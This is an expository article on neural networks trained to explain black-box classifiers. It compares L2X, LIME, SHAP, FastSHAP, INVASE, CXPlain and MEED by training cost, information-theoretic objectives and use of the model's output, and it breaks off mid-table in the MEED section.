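# Neural networks that explain black-box models, and what they should take as input

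## What is a neural explainer, and why train one?

A neural explainer is a neural network that marks which parts of an input another model relied on. The other model might classify film reviews as positive or negative, or name the animal in a photograph. It is a black box if people can use only its inputs and outputs, perhaps because the owner keeps its inner workings private or because people can't interpret its few million internal numbers. Machine-learning researchers have been building neural explainers since the late 2010s. In *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020) introduced MEED, a method that gives the explainer the black box's output along with the input. They argued that this extra information would make explanations reflect the model more closely and make the explainer easier to train.

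### One review and ten words

In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) trained a small neural network to classify film reviews from IMDB, and then trained an explainer, L2X, for that network. One review praises two actors who "shine in this sterling example of brotherly love", and the network labels it positive. Each word of the review is a feature. An importance score measures how much a feature mattered to the output, so "sterling" might score high and "Baltimore", the film's setting, close to zero.

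L2X uses the scores to make a mask that determines which words stay visible. The network takes 400 word positions, so Chen and colleagues padded short reviews and cut long ones (the average review has 231 words). The mask is a row of 400 numbers, with ones for the ten highest-scoring words and zeros for the rest. During training, the numbers can also lie between zero and one. L2X multiplies the list of numbers that represents each word by that word's mask value, so a mask value of 0.7 scales the list to 70 percent.

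L2X chooses words separately for each review, so the technique is called instance-wise feature selection. Ordinary feature selection picks one set of useful words for a whole dataset, and would probably leave out a word as rare as "sterling". To test whether the ten words determined the decision, Chen and colleagues fed only those words back to the network, which gave the same label as before on over 90 percent of the test reviews. This test measures fidelity, which is how well one can recover the black box's output from the selected features alone.

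An explainer has to account for the network's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. Another review in the same set calls Bollywood "just a parasite of Hollywood". Its true label is negative, but the network called it positive. An explainer that highlighted the insults would show why the review is negative, when its task is to find whatever pushed the network towards "positive", however silly. People are often looking for silly reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. It relied on words like "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had picked up a quirk of the message headers.

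### Querying the model afresh for every input

Ribeiro and colleagues found this with LIME, a method that involves no trained explainer at all. To explain one review, LIME makes thousands of damaged copies with random words missing, sends each copy to the black box and records the output. It then fits a linear model, in which every word has a weight and the weights of the words present add up to the prediction. The fit minimises

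$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2,$$

where $f(z)$ is the black box's output on a damaged copy $z$, $g(z)$ is the linear model's output, and $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the original. A cap on the number of words keeps the result readable. The weights are the explanation, and they hold only for this review and its near neighbours. For the next review LIME starts again from nothing. On a 2016 laptop, 5,000 damaged copies took under three seconds when the black box was a random forest (a large set of decision trees). One image took about ten minutes when it was Inception, Google's image classifier.

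*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores features using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose that, for the review "great fun", a black box gives a probability of 0.5 for "positive" when both words are hidden, 0.8 for "great" alone, 0.7 for "fun" alone and 0.9 for the two together. "Great" adds 0.3 if it is revealed first and 0.2 if it is revealed second. Its score, called the Shapley value, is the average, 0.25. "Fun" adds 0.2 or 0.1, so it scores 0.15. The two scores sum to 0.4, the difference between 0.5 and 0.9. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive scoring method has this property along with two others that most people would want. One of those two is that a feature's score should not fall when its contribution to the output grows.

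Calculating Shapley values exactly means trying every subset of the features, and $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 features, or about a million subsets. An average IMDB review would need around $10^{69}$. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP people use on black boxes, therefore samples some of the subsets and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs, much as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee chose the weights so that using all the subsets would give the exact Shapley values. Chen and colleagues estimate that LIME and Kernel SHAP both need thousands of runs of the black box per explanation.

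Both methods also depend on what replaces a hidden feature. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, each equal to 1. With a starting point of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit, but with (1, 0), the second gets all of it. Both answers are valid. A trained explainer requires the same kind of choice, because someone has to decide what its mask substitutes for a hidden word.

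### Training once

Developers train a neural explainer in advance by running the black box on a large collection of inputs and using its outputs as training data. The explainer can then explain each new input in one forward pass, a single run through the network. This is usually called amortization, because the computation spent on training is spread over all later explanations. Some explainers learn to reproduce the scores of a slow method. L2X and MEED instead train the explainer to select features from which a second network, called the predictor, can estimate the black box's output.

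Liang and colleagues timed these methods on IMDB reviews with one Nvidia Tesla M40 graphics processor (GPU). LIME took about 0.03 seconds per review and SHAP 0.04, while L2X, MEED and two other trained explainers took 0.0001. On photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, LIME took about one second, SHAP two and the trained explainers 0.005. The trained explainers were therefore 200 to 400 times faster, not counting training time.

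How much that matters depends on the black box. At LIME's pace, explaining all 25,000 reviews in the IMDB test set would take twelve and a half minutes, and few people would train a network to avoid that wait. But the black box here was small. When each query is slow, the thousands of queries per explanation take up most of the time. Simple gradient methods were faster still, at 0.00005 seconds per review. They compute how the output would shift if each input number changed slightly, which requires access to the model's internals, so they can't be used on a true black box.

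### When the training pays off

A neural explainer breaks even when the number of explanations reaches its training time divided by the time saved on each explanation. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports these times for a network trained to output Shapley values directly. For 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, Kernel SHAP took 454 minutes. FastSHAP took 0.04 minutes, after 694 minutes of training, so it breaks even at about 1,530 images. On a smaller set of larger photographs, where training was shorter and Kernel SHAP slower, it breaks even at only about 135. Compared with Grad-CAM, a quick method that uses the classifier's internal gradients, FastSHAP would have to explain some two million CIFAR-10 images to break even.

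Current image classifiers are larger, and the slow methods have changed too. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained an explainer for a vision transformer, a classifier that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Training took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs, or about two hours for a faster variant with a small loss of quality. Each explanation then took 0.016 seconds. They compared the explainer with three methods that run the classifier many times per image. ViT-CX scores patches by their effect on the output, TIS removes subsets of patches, and MDA runs a separate optimisation for each image.

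| Slow method | Seconds per image | Break-even after 4.5 hours of training | Break-even after 2 hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | 0.860 | 19,190 images | 8,530 images |
| TIS | 1.167 | 14,070 images | 6,250 images |
| MDA | 13.645 | 1,190 images | 530 images |

These figures compare hours on the clock. Training occupied four GPUs and the per-image times come from one, so anyone who pays by the GPU-hour should multiply the break-even points by roughly four, which puts ViT-CX at about 77,000 images and MDA at about 4,800. (The cards were different models, so this is approximate.)

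The trained explainer never makes up its training time against the fastest methods. Grad-CAM took 0.014 seconds per image and LeGrad, another gradient method, took 0.006, so the trained explainer is only worth using in their place if its explanations are better. Schinagl and colleagues measured quality partly by deletion. They removed pixels in order of importance, starting with the most important, and averaged the probability that the classifier still gave its original answer. Lower is better, and the trained explainer scored 0.138, compared with 0.167 for LeGrad and 0.286 for Grad-CAM. However, it had an advantage because its training optimised a smoothed version of the same test. The training also passes gradients back through the classifier, so unlike L2X, it needs more than the classifier's outputs.

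Every new black box needs a new explainer, a limitation that Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge. Even with the two-hour training, a company that replaces its classifier every month and currently uses TIS would have to explain more than 6,250 images a month before the explainer saved time. Reusing explainers may reduce this problem somewhat, since one trained for a vision transformer lost less accuracy on a related model than MDA's explanations did.

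A fast explainer can also be inaccurate on particular inputs even when its average accuracy is good. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, show a restaurant review that a language model had classified as negative. A slow, high-quality method attributed the classification partly to the words "not amazing", but the explainer trained to imitate such methods missed them. They propose using the slow method only for some inputs. In one version, they train several explainers from different random starting points, treat disagreement among them as a warning, and blend in a slower estimate for the inputs where they disagree most. *GRALIS* (2026) makes a related criticism of trained explainers in general, which is that their error on a new input is hard to determine, whereas some slower methods come with a guarantee.

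### Two meanings of "surrogate"

The literature uses "surrogate" in two different senses. In the older sense, a surrogate is a simple model that imitates the black box, such as a short decision tree that gives nearly the same answers as a large network. *φ-Table* (2025) traces this work to the 1990s, when Craven and Shavlik extracted readable trees from trained networks. LIME's linear model is a surrogate in this sense, although it imitates the black box only near one input.

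In the newer sense, a surrogate is a network that replaces a slow explanation procedure. *GRAIL* (2026) describes an exact method that takes 17.9 seconds to explain a single heartbeat in an electrocardiogram. The paper uses "surrogate" for a learned explainer that is about a thousand times faster.

A simple model may misdescribe the black box, while a network that imitates an explanation procedure may copy that procedure badly. Even a perfect copy inherits the procedure's errors. A network trained to reproduce LIME's scores can have both problems. Jethani and colleagues use "surrogate" differently, to mean a copy of the black box that can handle hidden features, similar to the predictors in L2X and MEED.

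### Four measures of information

Much of the work on explainers states its goals in terms of information. Suppose a black box labels half of all reviews positive and half negative, and someone wants to guess the next review's label.

Entropy measures the uncertainty in bits: $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability of label $y$. When none of the review is visible, the two labels are equally likely and the entropy is 1 bit. If ten visible words make one label 90 percent likely, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

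Mutual information is the amount by which the words reduce the uncertainty, averaged over reviews. In symbols, it is $I(X_S;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S)$, where $X_S$ is the selected words and $Y$ is the black box's label. If every review's ten words leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. It would be 0 if the words revealed nothing about the label and 1 bit if they always determined it. Chen and colleagues built L2X to select the words that maximize mutual information.

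Cross-entropy, $H(p,q) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 q(y)$, measures how well the probabilities $q$ predict a label $y$ whose true probabilities are $p$. If the ten words make "positive" 90 percent likely but the predictor gives it 80 percent, the cross-entropy is 0.52 bits. You can think of this as the average length of a message that reports the label in a code designed for the predictor's probabilities. Even a perfect predictor would have a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits, because the label is still uncertain given the words. Chen and colleagues proved that the selection with the highest mutual information also has the shortest expected message, provided the code uses the true probabilities given the selected words.

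The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the excess of the cross-entropy over the entropy, $D(p\,\|\,q) = H(p,q) - H(p)$. It is 0.05 bits here, where the predictor says 80 percent and the true probability is 90 percent. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Swapping the two gives 0.06 bits, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. The predictor cannot change the entropy of the black box's output, so for a fixed selection of words, training it to lower the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. Papers use either one. Most software uses natural logarithms instead of base 2, which multiplies every figure by 0.69, so a predictor that always answers fifty-fifty has a loss of 0.69 rather than 1.

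## How can an explainer be trained when no correct explanations exist?

Developers can't train an explainer on correct answers, as they would train an image classifier on labeled photographs, because nobody knows, for example, which ten words of a review a black box relied on. Instead, they can measure how well a second network predicts the black box's output from the selected features, hide part of the input and run the black box again, or train the explainer to copy the scores of a slower explanation method.

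### Predicting the output from the selected features

L2X uses a second network, the predictor, and looks for the set of features with the highest mutual information. To see why L2X has to consider sets, take a small black box whose input is three bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It computes the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and ignores the third.

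| First bit | Second bit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. Learning only that the first bit is 0 leaves the odds even, so the first bit alone carries 0 bits of information about the output, and the same is true of the second. Together they determine the output, so the pair carries 1 bit. Scoring the features one at a time would therefore rank the two useful bits no higher than the useless one. Chen and colleagues tested methods on a continuous version of this problem, with ten inputs of which two mattered jointly, and L2X was among those that did best.

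In symbols, L2X looks for the explainer $E$ that solves

$$\max_{E}\; I(X_S;Y)\quad\text{where } S = E(X) \text{ contains } k \text{ features.}$$

The mutual information can be rewritten as

$$I(X_S;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X_S) = H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(Y\mid X_S)\bigr].$$

The explainer can't change $H(Y)$, so only the last term matters. Unfortunately, $p(Y\mid X_S)$ is the black box's average output over all reviews with these ten words in these positions, and hardly any two reviews share ten words in the same positions. L2X therefore replaces $p$ with the predictor's estimate, $q$. Because cross-entropy is never smaller than entropy, the replacement can only lower the total:

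$$I(X_S;Y) \;\geq\; H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log q(Y\mid X_S)\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is called a variational lower bound, and it is lower than the mutual information by the average KL divergence between $p$ and $q$. In the earlier example, the mutual information is 0.53 bits and the KL divergence is 0.05 bits, so the bound is 0.48 bits. Training adjusts both networks together to raise the bound. A better predictor reduces the KL divergence, and a better explainer raises the mutual information. A selection that the predictor handles well can also give a higher bound than a more informative one that it handles badly.

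Chen and colleagues use a single predictor for all of the about $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ ways to choose ten of 400 word positions.

### Making a choice differentiable

Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each internal number would affect the loss. Picking the ten highest-scoring words gives no useful gradient, because a slightly higher score for "sterling" doesn't change the selection unless it moves the word into the top ten, where it abruptly replaces another word.

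L2X gets round this with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which starts by turning the choice of a word into a lottery. The explainer gives each word a probability $p_i$. The lottery draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each word, converts it into noise, $G_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, and adds the noise to $\log p_i$. With this type of noise, word $i$ has the highest total with probability exactly $p_i$. L2X then replaces the single winner with shares that sum to 1:

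$$C_i = \frac{\exp\bigl((\log p_i + G_i)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl((\log p_j + G_j)/\tau\bigr)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the result is to winner-takes-all. Here is one draw for three words, with random numbers 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4:

| Word | Probability | Log probability plus noise | Share at $\tau = 1$ | Share at $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sterling" | 0.6 | −0.14 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
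| "shine" | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| "Baltimore" | 0.1 | −2.22 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which makes the mask almost all-or-nothing. A small change in any probability still shifts the shares a little, so gradients can pass from the predictor's loss back to the explainer. To select ten words, L2X repeats the draw ten times and gives each word its highest share from the ten draws. If two draws land on the same word, the mask keeps fewer than ten words. After training, L2X drops the noise.

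L2X needs no human labels. It runs the black box only once per training review, with the complete text as input, and uses the output probabilities as the predictor's targets.

### Variable length and brevity

A user of L2X has to choose $k$ in advance, and the same $k$ applies to a one-line rave and a long, mixed review. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number vary. Their explainer minimises

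$$D\bigl(p(Y\mid x)\,\|\,p(Y\mid x_S)\bigr) + \lambda\,|S|,$$

averaged over inputs. The KL divergence compares what the whole input implies about the label with what the selected features imply, and $\lambda$ is a charge for each feature. In the XOR example with $\lambda = 0.1$ bits, selecting nothing costs 1 bit, selecting one of the useful bits costs 1.1 and selecting both costs 0.2. If $\lambda$ were above 0.5, the cheapest explanation would be an empty one. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, note that a good value of $\lambda$ is hard to find in practice.

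INVASE keeps or drops each feature with its own weighted coin toss. Gradients can't pass through a coin toss, so the explainer learns by trial and error with actor-critic training, a technique from reinforcement learning. Panda (2021), in a survey article also titled *INVASE*, sets out the formulas, which amount to this procedure:

1. The explainer (the actor) gives each feature a probability, and the coin tosses produce a mask.
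2. The predictor (the critic) estimates the label from the masked input, while a third network, the baseline, estimates it from the complete input.
3. The predictor's loss minus the baseline's loss serves as an estimate of the KL divergence. If the predictor gives the right label 80 percent and the baseline gives it 90 percent, the difference is 0.17 bits.
4. The algorithm adds the charge for the selected features and adjusts the explainer so that masks with low totals become more likely.

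INVASE tries whole sets of features, so it can find the XOR pair even though adding either bit alone makes the total worse. But its feedback is noisy. Chen and colleagues preferred Gumbel-softmax partly because its gradients had shown lower variance in practice than those of trial-and-error methods.

INVASE also differs from L2X in what it explains. Its predictor learns the true labels in the dataset, so *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) treats the predictor itself as the model being explained. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) says INVASE's purpose is to reduce overfitting in predictive models, which has little to do with black boxes. Senetaire and colleagues classify INVASE as a way to mimic a given model, but this fits only if the developer replaces the true labels with that model's outputs.

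VIBI, by Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, keeps L2X's fixed $k$ and its Gumbel-softmax sampling but adds a term for brevity. It maximizes

$$I(X_S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;X_S),$$

where the second term is the information that the selection carries about the review as a whole. Bang and colleagues imagine a review that says "great" many times and compare two explanations, "great, great" and "great, thought-provoking". Both contain two words. They argue that the penalty favours the latter, because the repeated word shares more information with the review.

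VIBI's training probably doesn't enforce this. The brevity term is as hard to calculate as the other one, so VIBI replaces it with an upper bound, the KL divergence between the explainer's selection probabilities and a fixed reference distribution. The bound depends on how the explainer spreads its probability over word positions, not on which words are in them. If the reference treats all positions alike, an explainer that is equally confident about the two pairs gets the same penalty for each. Any preference for "thought-provoking" then has to come from the prediction term, which L2X also has.

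All of these methods share a weakness, which is that the predictor is a new network and may use information that the black box ignores. *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining(XCR)* (2022) describes training VIBI on the true labels in place of the black box's outputs and getting features that were similar or better. The paper concludes that imitating the black box may be unnecessary, since the goal is to extract useful features. For someone who wants to understand a particular model, the same result is a warning. If an explainer picks much the same words with the model taken out of the process, they may say more about film reviews than about the model. (When a black box is very accurate, its outputs nearly match the labels, so some similarity is inevitable.)

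The predictor also learns only from the explainer's masks, so a mask can convey the answer through which words it keeps. REAL-X and *Hide&Seek* try to prevent this.

### Running the black box on masked inputs

Developers don't need a predictor if they give the masked input to the model they want to explain. Dabkowski and Gal trained an explainer for image classifiers this way in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017). They wanted a region that is sufficient (the classifier still recognises the object from it alone) and whose removal is destructive (the classifier no longer recognises the object without it). The smallest regions that meet each condition can differ a lot. In one photograph of seals, the classifier was over 90 percent confident when it saw only part of a single face with whiskers, but destroying the prediction meant removing a much larger area.

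The explainer receives an image and the name of a class $c$, and outputs a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1. Its loss is

$$\lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(M) + \lambda_2 \mathrm{AV}(M) - \log f_c(X_M) + \lambda_3 f_c(X_{1-M})^{\lambda_4}.$$

Here $f_c(X_M)$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$ when it receives only the selected region, and $f_c(X_{1-M})$ is its probability when it receives everything else. $\mathrm{TV}$ penalises ragged masks and $\mathrm{AV}$ penalises large ones. Dabkowski and Gal set $\lambda_3$ to 5 and $\lambda_4$ to 0.3. The small exponent keeps the last term large even when the object is nearly gone. If removing the region leaves a probability of 0.01, the term is still about 1.26. Without the exponent it would be 0.05, and lowering the probability further would barely reduce the loss.

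The classifier's parameters stay fixed during training. Gradients pass back through the classifier to the mask and then to the explainer, so the classifier is not strictly a black box, despite the paper's title. After training, the explainer runs without the classifier.

At first, the explainer always received the correct class during training, and it learned to ignore the class and mask the most prominent object. Dabkowski and Gal fixed this by supplying a false class 30 percent of the time and applying only the size penalty in those cases, which made an empty mask the best response. An explainer will therefore not necessarily use the extra information it is given.

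Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, in *What You See is What You Classify* (2022), removed the need to name a class. Their explainer produces one mask for every class in a single forward pass, so for a standard photograph collection with 20 classes, it outputs 20 masks. Each training step uses the labels to sort these masks. If a photograph contains a dog and a bicycle, the training merges those two masks into a target mask, keeping the higher value at each pixel, and merges the other 18 into a non-target mask. It then runs the frozen classifier twice, on the target region and on the rest of the image. The loss has four parts:

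- a cross-entropy term, which is low if the classifier finds the dog and the bicycle in the target region;
- an entropy term, which is low if the rest of the image leaves the classifier undecided among the classes;
- an area term, which keeps both merged masks small and holds the mask of each class that is present between a minimum and a maximum size;
- a smoothness term.

Without the area term, a mask that kept the whole image would be ideal.

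Stalder and colleagues chose to sort the masks by the true labels, although the classifier's own predictions would also have worked. They assume that the classifier is very accurate on its training images, and they acknowledge that its predictions might work better if it often predicted objects that weren't there. The choice matters most when the classifier is wrong. If it mistakes a dog for a cat, using the true label trains the explainer to locate a dog.

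Training on masked inputs doesn't require gradients from the black box. *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2024) uses trial and error, as INVASE does, but with the black box in place of the predictor. The explainer samples masks, and the reward for each mask is the black box's probability for the class divided by the number of features kept. Keeping ten words for a probability of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.09, while keeping five for a probability of 0.8 gives 0.16. Training requires one run of the black box for every sampled mask.

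Whether or not the explainer's training uses gradients, the black-box model has to process inputs unlike any in its own training data. Dabkowski and Gal point out that painting a region green may suggest grass to the classifier and so raise the probability of "giraffe". They also show a mask that changes a photograph almost invisibly but stops the classifier from recognising the tabby cat in it. Such a mask scores well for destroying the prediction but does not help locate the cat. To discourage this, they penalised roughness and produced masks at a quarter of the image's resolution. They also varied what replaced the hidden region, using a heavily blurred copy of the image half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise. These measures make such masks harder to learn, but Dabkowski and Gal accept that some may still occur.

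### Learning from slower methods

A developer can also run a slow explanation method on the training inputs and teach a network to reproduce its scores. *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) uses one of the simplest methods. It hides each feature in turn, for example by replacing it with zero or its average value, and records how much the black box's error rises. Dividing each rise by the total gives every feature a share, and the explainer learns to predict these shares by minimising a KL divergence.

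With $N$ training inputs and $p$ features, this takes $N(p+1)$ runs of the black box. For the 25,000 IMDB training reviews, each with 400 word positions, that would be about ten million runs, compared with 25,000 for L2X. Schwab and Karlen reduce the number of runs for images by hiding blocks of pixels. They also train several explainers on random resamples of the data and use the spread of their scores to measure uncertainty.

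Hiding one feature at a time works poorly on XOR if hidden bits are set to zero. For the input (1, 1), hiding either bit changes the output, so each gets half the credit. For (0, 1), the second bit gets all of it. For (0, 0), hiding a bit changes nothing, and the formula divides zero by zero. The method also gives no credit to two words in a review if either one alone is enough for the prediction.

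CXPlain's targets also depend on the true labels, because it measures error. In the Bollywood review that the network wrongly classified as positive, hiding a word that pushed the network towards "positive" would lower the error, so the word's contribution would be negative. The shares are only guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1 if no feature misleads the model, but people are often looking for misleading features.

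L2E, by Situ, Zukerman and colleagues (2021), can copy almost any method that scores words, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. (Their paper is also called *Learning to Explain*.) It first runs the slow method on every training document, then trains an explainer on the documents, the black box's predicted labels and the scores. Since a method like LIME can give different scores each time it runs, L2E learns the order or rough size of the scores instead of their exact values. One version learns which word of each pair has the larger score, and the other sorts words into five categories, from "high negative" to "high positive". Situ and colleagues recommend the first version for short texts, because an average IMDB review has over 26,000 pairs of words.

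L2E's explainer takes as input the document with the predicted label attached at both ends. This is a form of output feedback, though Situ and colleagues present it as a design detail and don't isolate its effect in their main experiments.

An explainer trained on another method's scores can outperform that method, although Pan and colleagues argue that it never can. On SST, a collection of film reviews, the words that Kernel SHAP ranked highest led the black box to its original label only 34 percent of the time, slightly less often than random words. With L2E, an explainer trained on those same scores reached 70 percent, probably because many of Kernel SHAP's errors were random and cancelled out over thousands of documents. Systematic errors would not cancel, so Pan and colleagues' objection still holds for those.

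### Training on the definition of a score

FastSHAP estimates Shapley values without any stored scores to copy. It uses the fact that Shapley values are the solution to a least-squares problem. Let $v(s)$ be the black box's output when only the features in the set $s$ are visible. The Shapley values $\phi$ minimise the weighted average of

$$\Bigl(v(s) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in s}\phi_i\Bigr)^2$$

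over all sets $s$, provided that they add up to the difference between the output with everything visible and the output with everything hidden.

In the "great fun" example, "great" alone raised the probability of "positive" by 0.3 and "fun" alone raised it by 0.2. The Shapley values, 0.25 and 0.15, each differ from these increases by 0.05, for a total squared error of 0.005. Scores of 0.3 and 0.1 also add up to 0.4, but they differ by 0 and 0.1, for a total of 0.01. No other split of the 0.4 has a lower total squared error than the Shapley values.

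The explainer can therefore learn from one random set at a time. Jethani and colleagues sample an input, a class and a set of features, compare $v(s)$ with the explainer's scores for that set, and adjust the explainer to reduce the squared error. They correct any error in the scores' total by spreading it equally over the features. For example, scores of 0.30 and 0.20 for "great fun" are 0.10 too high in total, so they subtract 0.05 from each. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the best possible explainer outputs exact Shapley values.

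Most models can't process an input with missing features, so FastSHAP usually obtains $v(s)$ from a surrogate, which learns to match the black box's outputs from inputs with randomly hidden features. The black box runs only on complete inputs. Unlike L2X's predictor, the surrogate is fully trained before the explainer's training starts, so it can't adapt to the explainer.

### Choosing between them

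The table shows what each method needs during training.

| Method | Gradients from the model | True labels | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X, VIBI | No | No | One per training input |
| INVASE | No | Yes, unless the model's outputs replace them | None, or one per training input |
| Dabkowski and Gal | Yes | Yes | Two per image at each training step |
| Stalder and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Two per image at each training step |
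| Pan and colleagues | No | No | One per sampled mask |
| CXPlain | No | Yes | One per feature, plus one, for each training input |
| L2E | Depends on the method it copies | No | Depends on the method it copies; thousands per document for LIME |
| FastSHAP with a surrogate | No | No | One per training input |

When a model is available only through a paid interface, L2X, VIBI and FastSHAP are the cheapest to train. They are also the methods that use a newly trained network in place of the black box, which can change the explanation.

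Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's income in dollars and ignores a second column that gives the same income in euros. If a developer runs the model itself with one column hidden at a time, only hiding the dollar column changes the output, so dollars get all the credit. A new predictor can recover the income from either column. L2X with $k = 1$ can then select either column equally well, and FastSHAP with a surrogate splits the credit equally. Jethani and colleagues present this as a benefit, because the scores reflect the information that each feature provides and not just the model's arithmetic. An auditor who wants to know which columns the model uses would call it an error. The same auditor might still want the surrogate's scores when checking whether decisions track applicants' ethnicity, which a model can pick up from postcodes even when ethnicity is not an input.

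Running the real model also has a drawback in this example, because replacing the dollar figure with an average creates applicants whose dollar and euro incomes contradict each other. This doesn't matter if the model ignores euros, but if it uses both columns, its output could be meaningless.

A new predictor avoids some of this problem because it trains on masked inputs, but the values that replace hidden features still matter. Senetaire and colleagues trained explainers and predictors on an artificial task in which five of eleven features determined the label and most feature values were close to zero. They replaced hidden features with constants from −10 to 9. Both the selections and the predictions got much worse when the constant fell outside the range −1 to 1, even if the predictor had first trained on random masks. This counts against FastSHAP's practice of marking hidden features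 with a value that never occurs in the data. They got better selections on this task by replacing hidden features with random draws from a realistic distribution and averaging the predictions. For photographs, realistic draws require a generative model, but they found that values copied at random from other inputs could work as well as a constant or better.

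## Why give the explainer the model's output?

In L2X, VIBI and CXPlain, the explainer receives only the input. Liang and colleagues thought this left something out. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, had defined an explanation as a function of a model and an input. Two banks can turn down the same applicant for different reasons, so the application form alone doesn't determine the explanation. If $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible inputs, $\mathcal{M}$ the set of models and $\mathcal{Z}$ the set of possible score lists, the explainer should be a mapping

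$$E: \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{M} \to \mathcal{Z}.$$

It is hard to feed a whole model to a neural network. Models come in many sizes and layouts, and the owner of a black box may not reveal its parameters at all. Liang and colleagues therefore settled for what they call a compromise, and used the model's output in place of the model:

$$E: \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{Y} \to \mathcal{Z},$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible outputs. For a film review, the explainer receives the text and two probabilities, such as 0.97 for "positive" and 0.03 for "negative". This is output feedback. It requires one run of the black box per explanation, which is rarely a burden, since anyone asking about a prediction usually has the prediction already.

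### Unrelated masks and weak training signals

Liang and colleagues wanted output feedback to ease two problems. The first, which they call the sanity problem, is that a mask may reflect the input and have little to do with the model. An explainer could learn that words like "excellent" tend to matter in film reviews and highlight them for every classifier, even one that relied on the review's length. They argue that this is more likely when the explainer's input includes nothing from the model.

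The other problem is information transmission. The explainer learns only from the predictor's errors, which pass back through the predictor and the random draw of words. When the predictor gets a review wrong, the explainer may have chosen bad words, or the predictor may not yet have learned to use good ones.

The output might help the explainer identify the words behind a prediction. Suppose a review mentions "superb acting" and a "tedious plot", and the black box classifies it as negative. An explainer that receives only the text has to infer that classification before it can pick the words responsible, so it has to learn much of the black box's own task. An explainer that also receives "negative" can pick "tedious" without that step.

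### How the output enters MEED

How MEED feeds the model's output to the explainer depends on the type of data. For text, MEED uses the L2X explainer, which has a local part that examines each word with its neighbours and a global part that summarises the review. The model's output passes through a network with three hidden layers of 100 units each, then joins the global part.

For images, a linear layer turns the model's output into a grid the size of the image, and MEED adds this grid to the image as an extra channel. For a 28 × 28 grayscale image of a handwritten digit, the layer turns two probabilities into 784 numbers.

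The time series came from people playing *Honor of Kings*, a mobile game, and the black box predicted from phone-sensor and touchscreen data whether a player was a teenager. Each sample covers three two-second stretches of play, with 643 measurements per stretch. A linear layer converts the black box's output into 3 × 643 numbers, which MEED adds to the sample as extra features, so each stretch has 1,286 features.

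The rest of MEED follows L2X, except that it adds an adversary. This is a second predictor that uses the unselected features, and the explainer learns to make it predict poorly.

An explainer can receive the model's output and still ignore it. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, the explainer ignored the class it was given until Dabkowski and Gal began supplying false ones. MEED's explainer receives only true outputs in training, but it evidently uses them, at least for text, because its fidelity on IMDB reviews fell when Liang and colleagues removed the output.

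### A warm start from gradients

MEED also addresses the weak training signal by borrowing scores from a fast method early in training. Liang and colleagues used Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input number by the gradient of the output with respect to that number. They took the absolute value of each product and rescaled the scores to add up to 1.

Let $z_j$ be the explainer's score for word $j$ and $r_j$ the borrowed score. In epoch $m$ (the $m$-th pass through the training data), MEED selects words using the blend

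$$\tilde{z}_j = \frac{\bigl(z_j^{\,m}\, r_j\bigr)^{1/(m+1)}}{\sum_i \bigl(z_i^{\,m}\, r_i\bigr)^{1/(m+1)}}.$$

The two scores have equal weight in the first epoch, but by the ninth the borrowed score has a tenth of the weight. The table below shows the effect on an explainer that starts out favouring the wrong word. It keeps the explainer's own scores fixed to isolate the formula's effect, although in practice they would change from epoch to epoch.

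| Word | Explainer's score | Borrowed score | Blend in epoch 1 | Blend in epoch 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sterling" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
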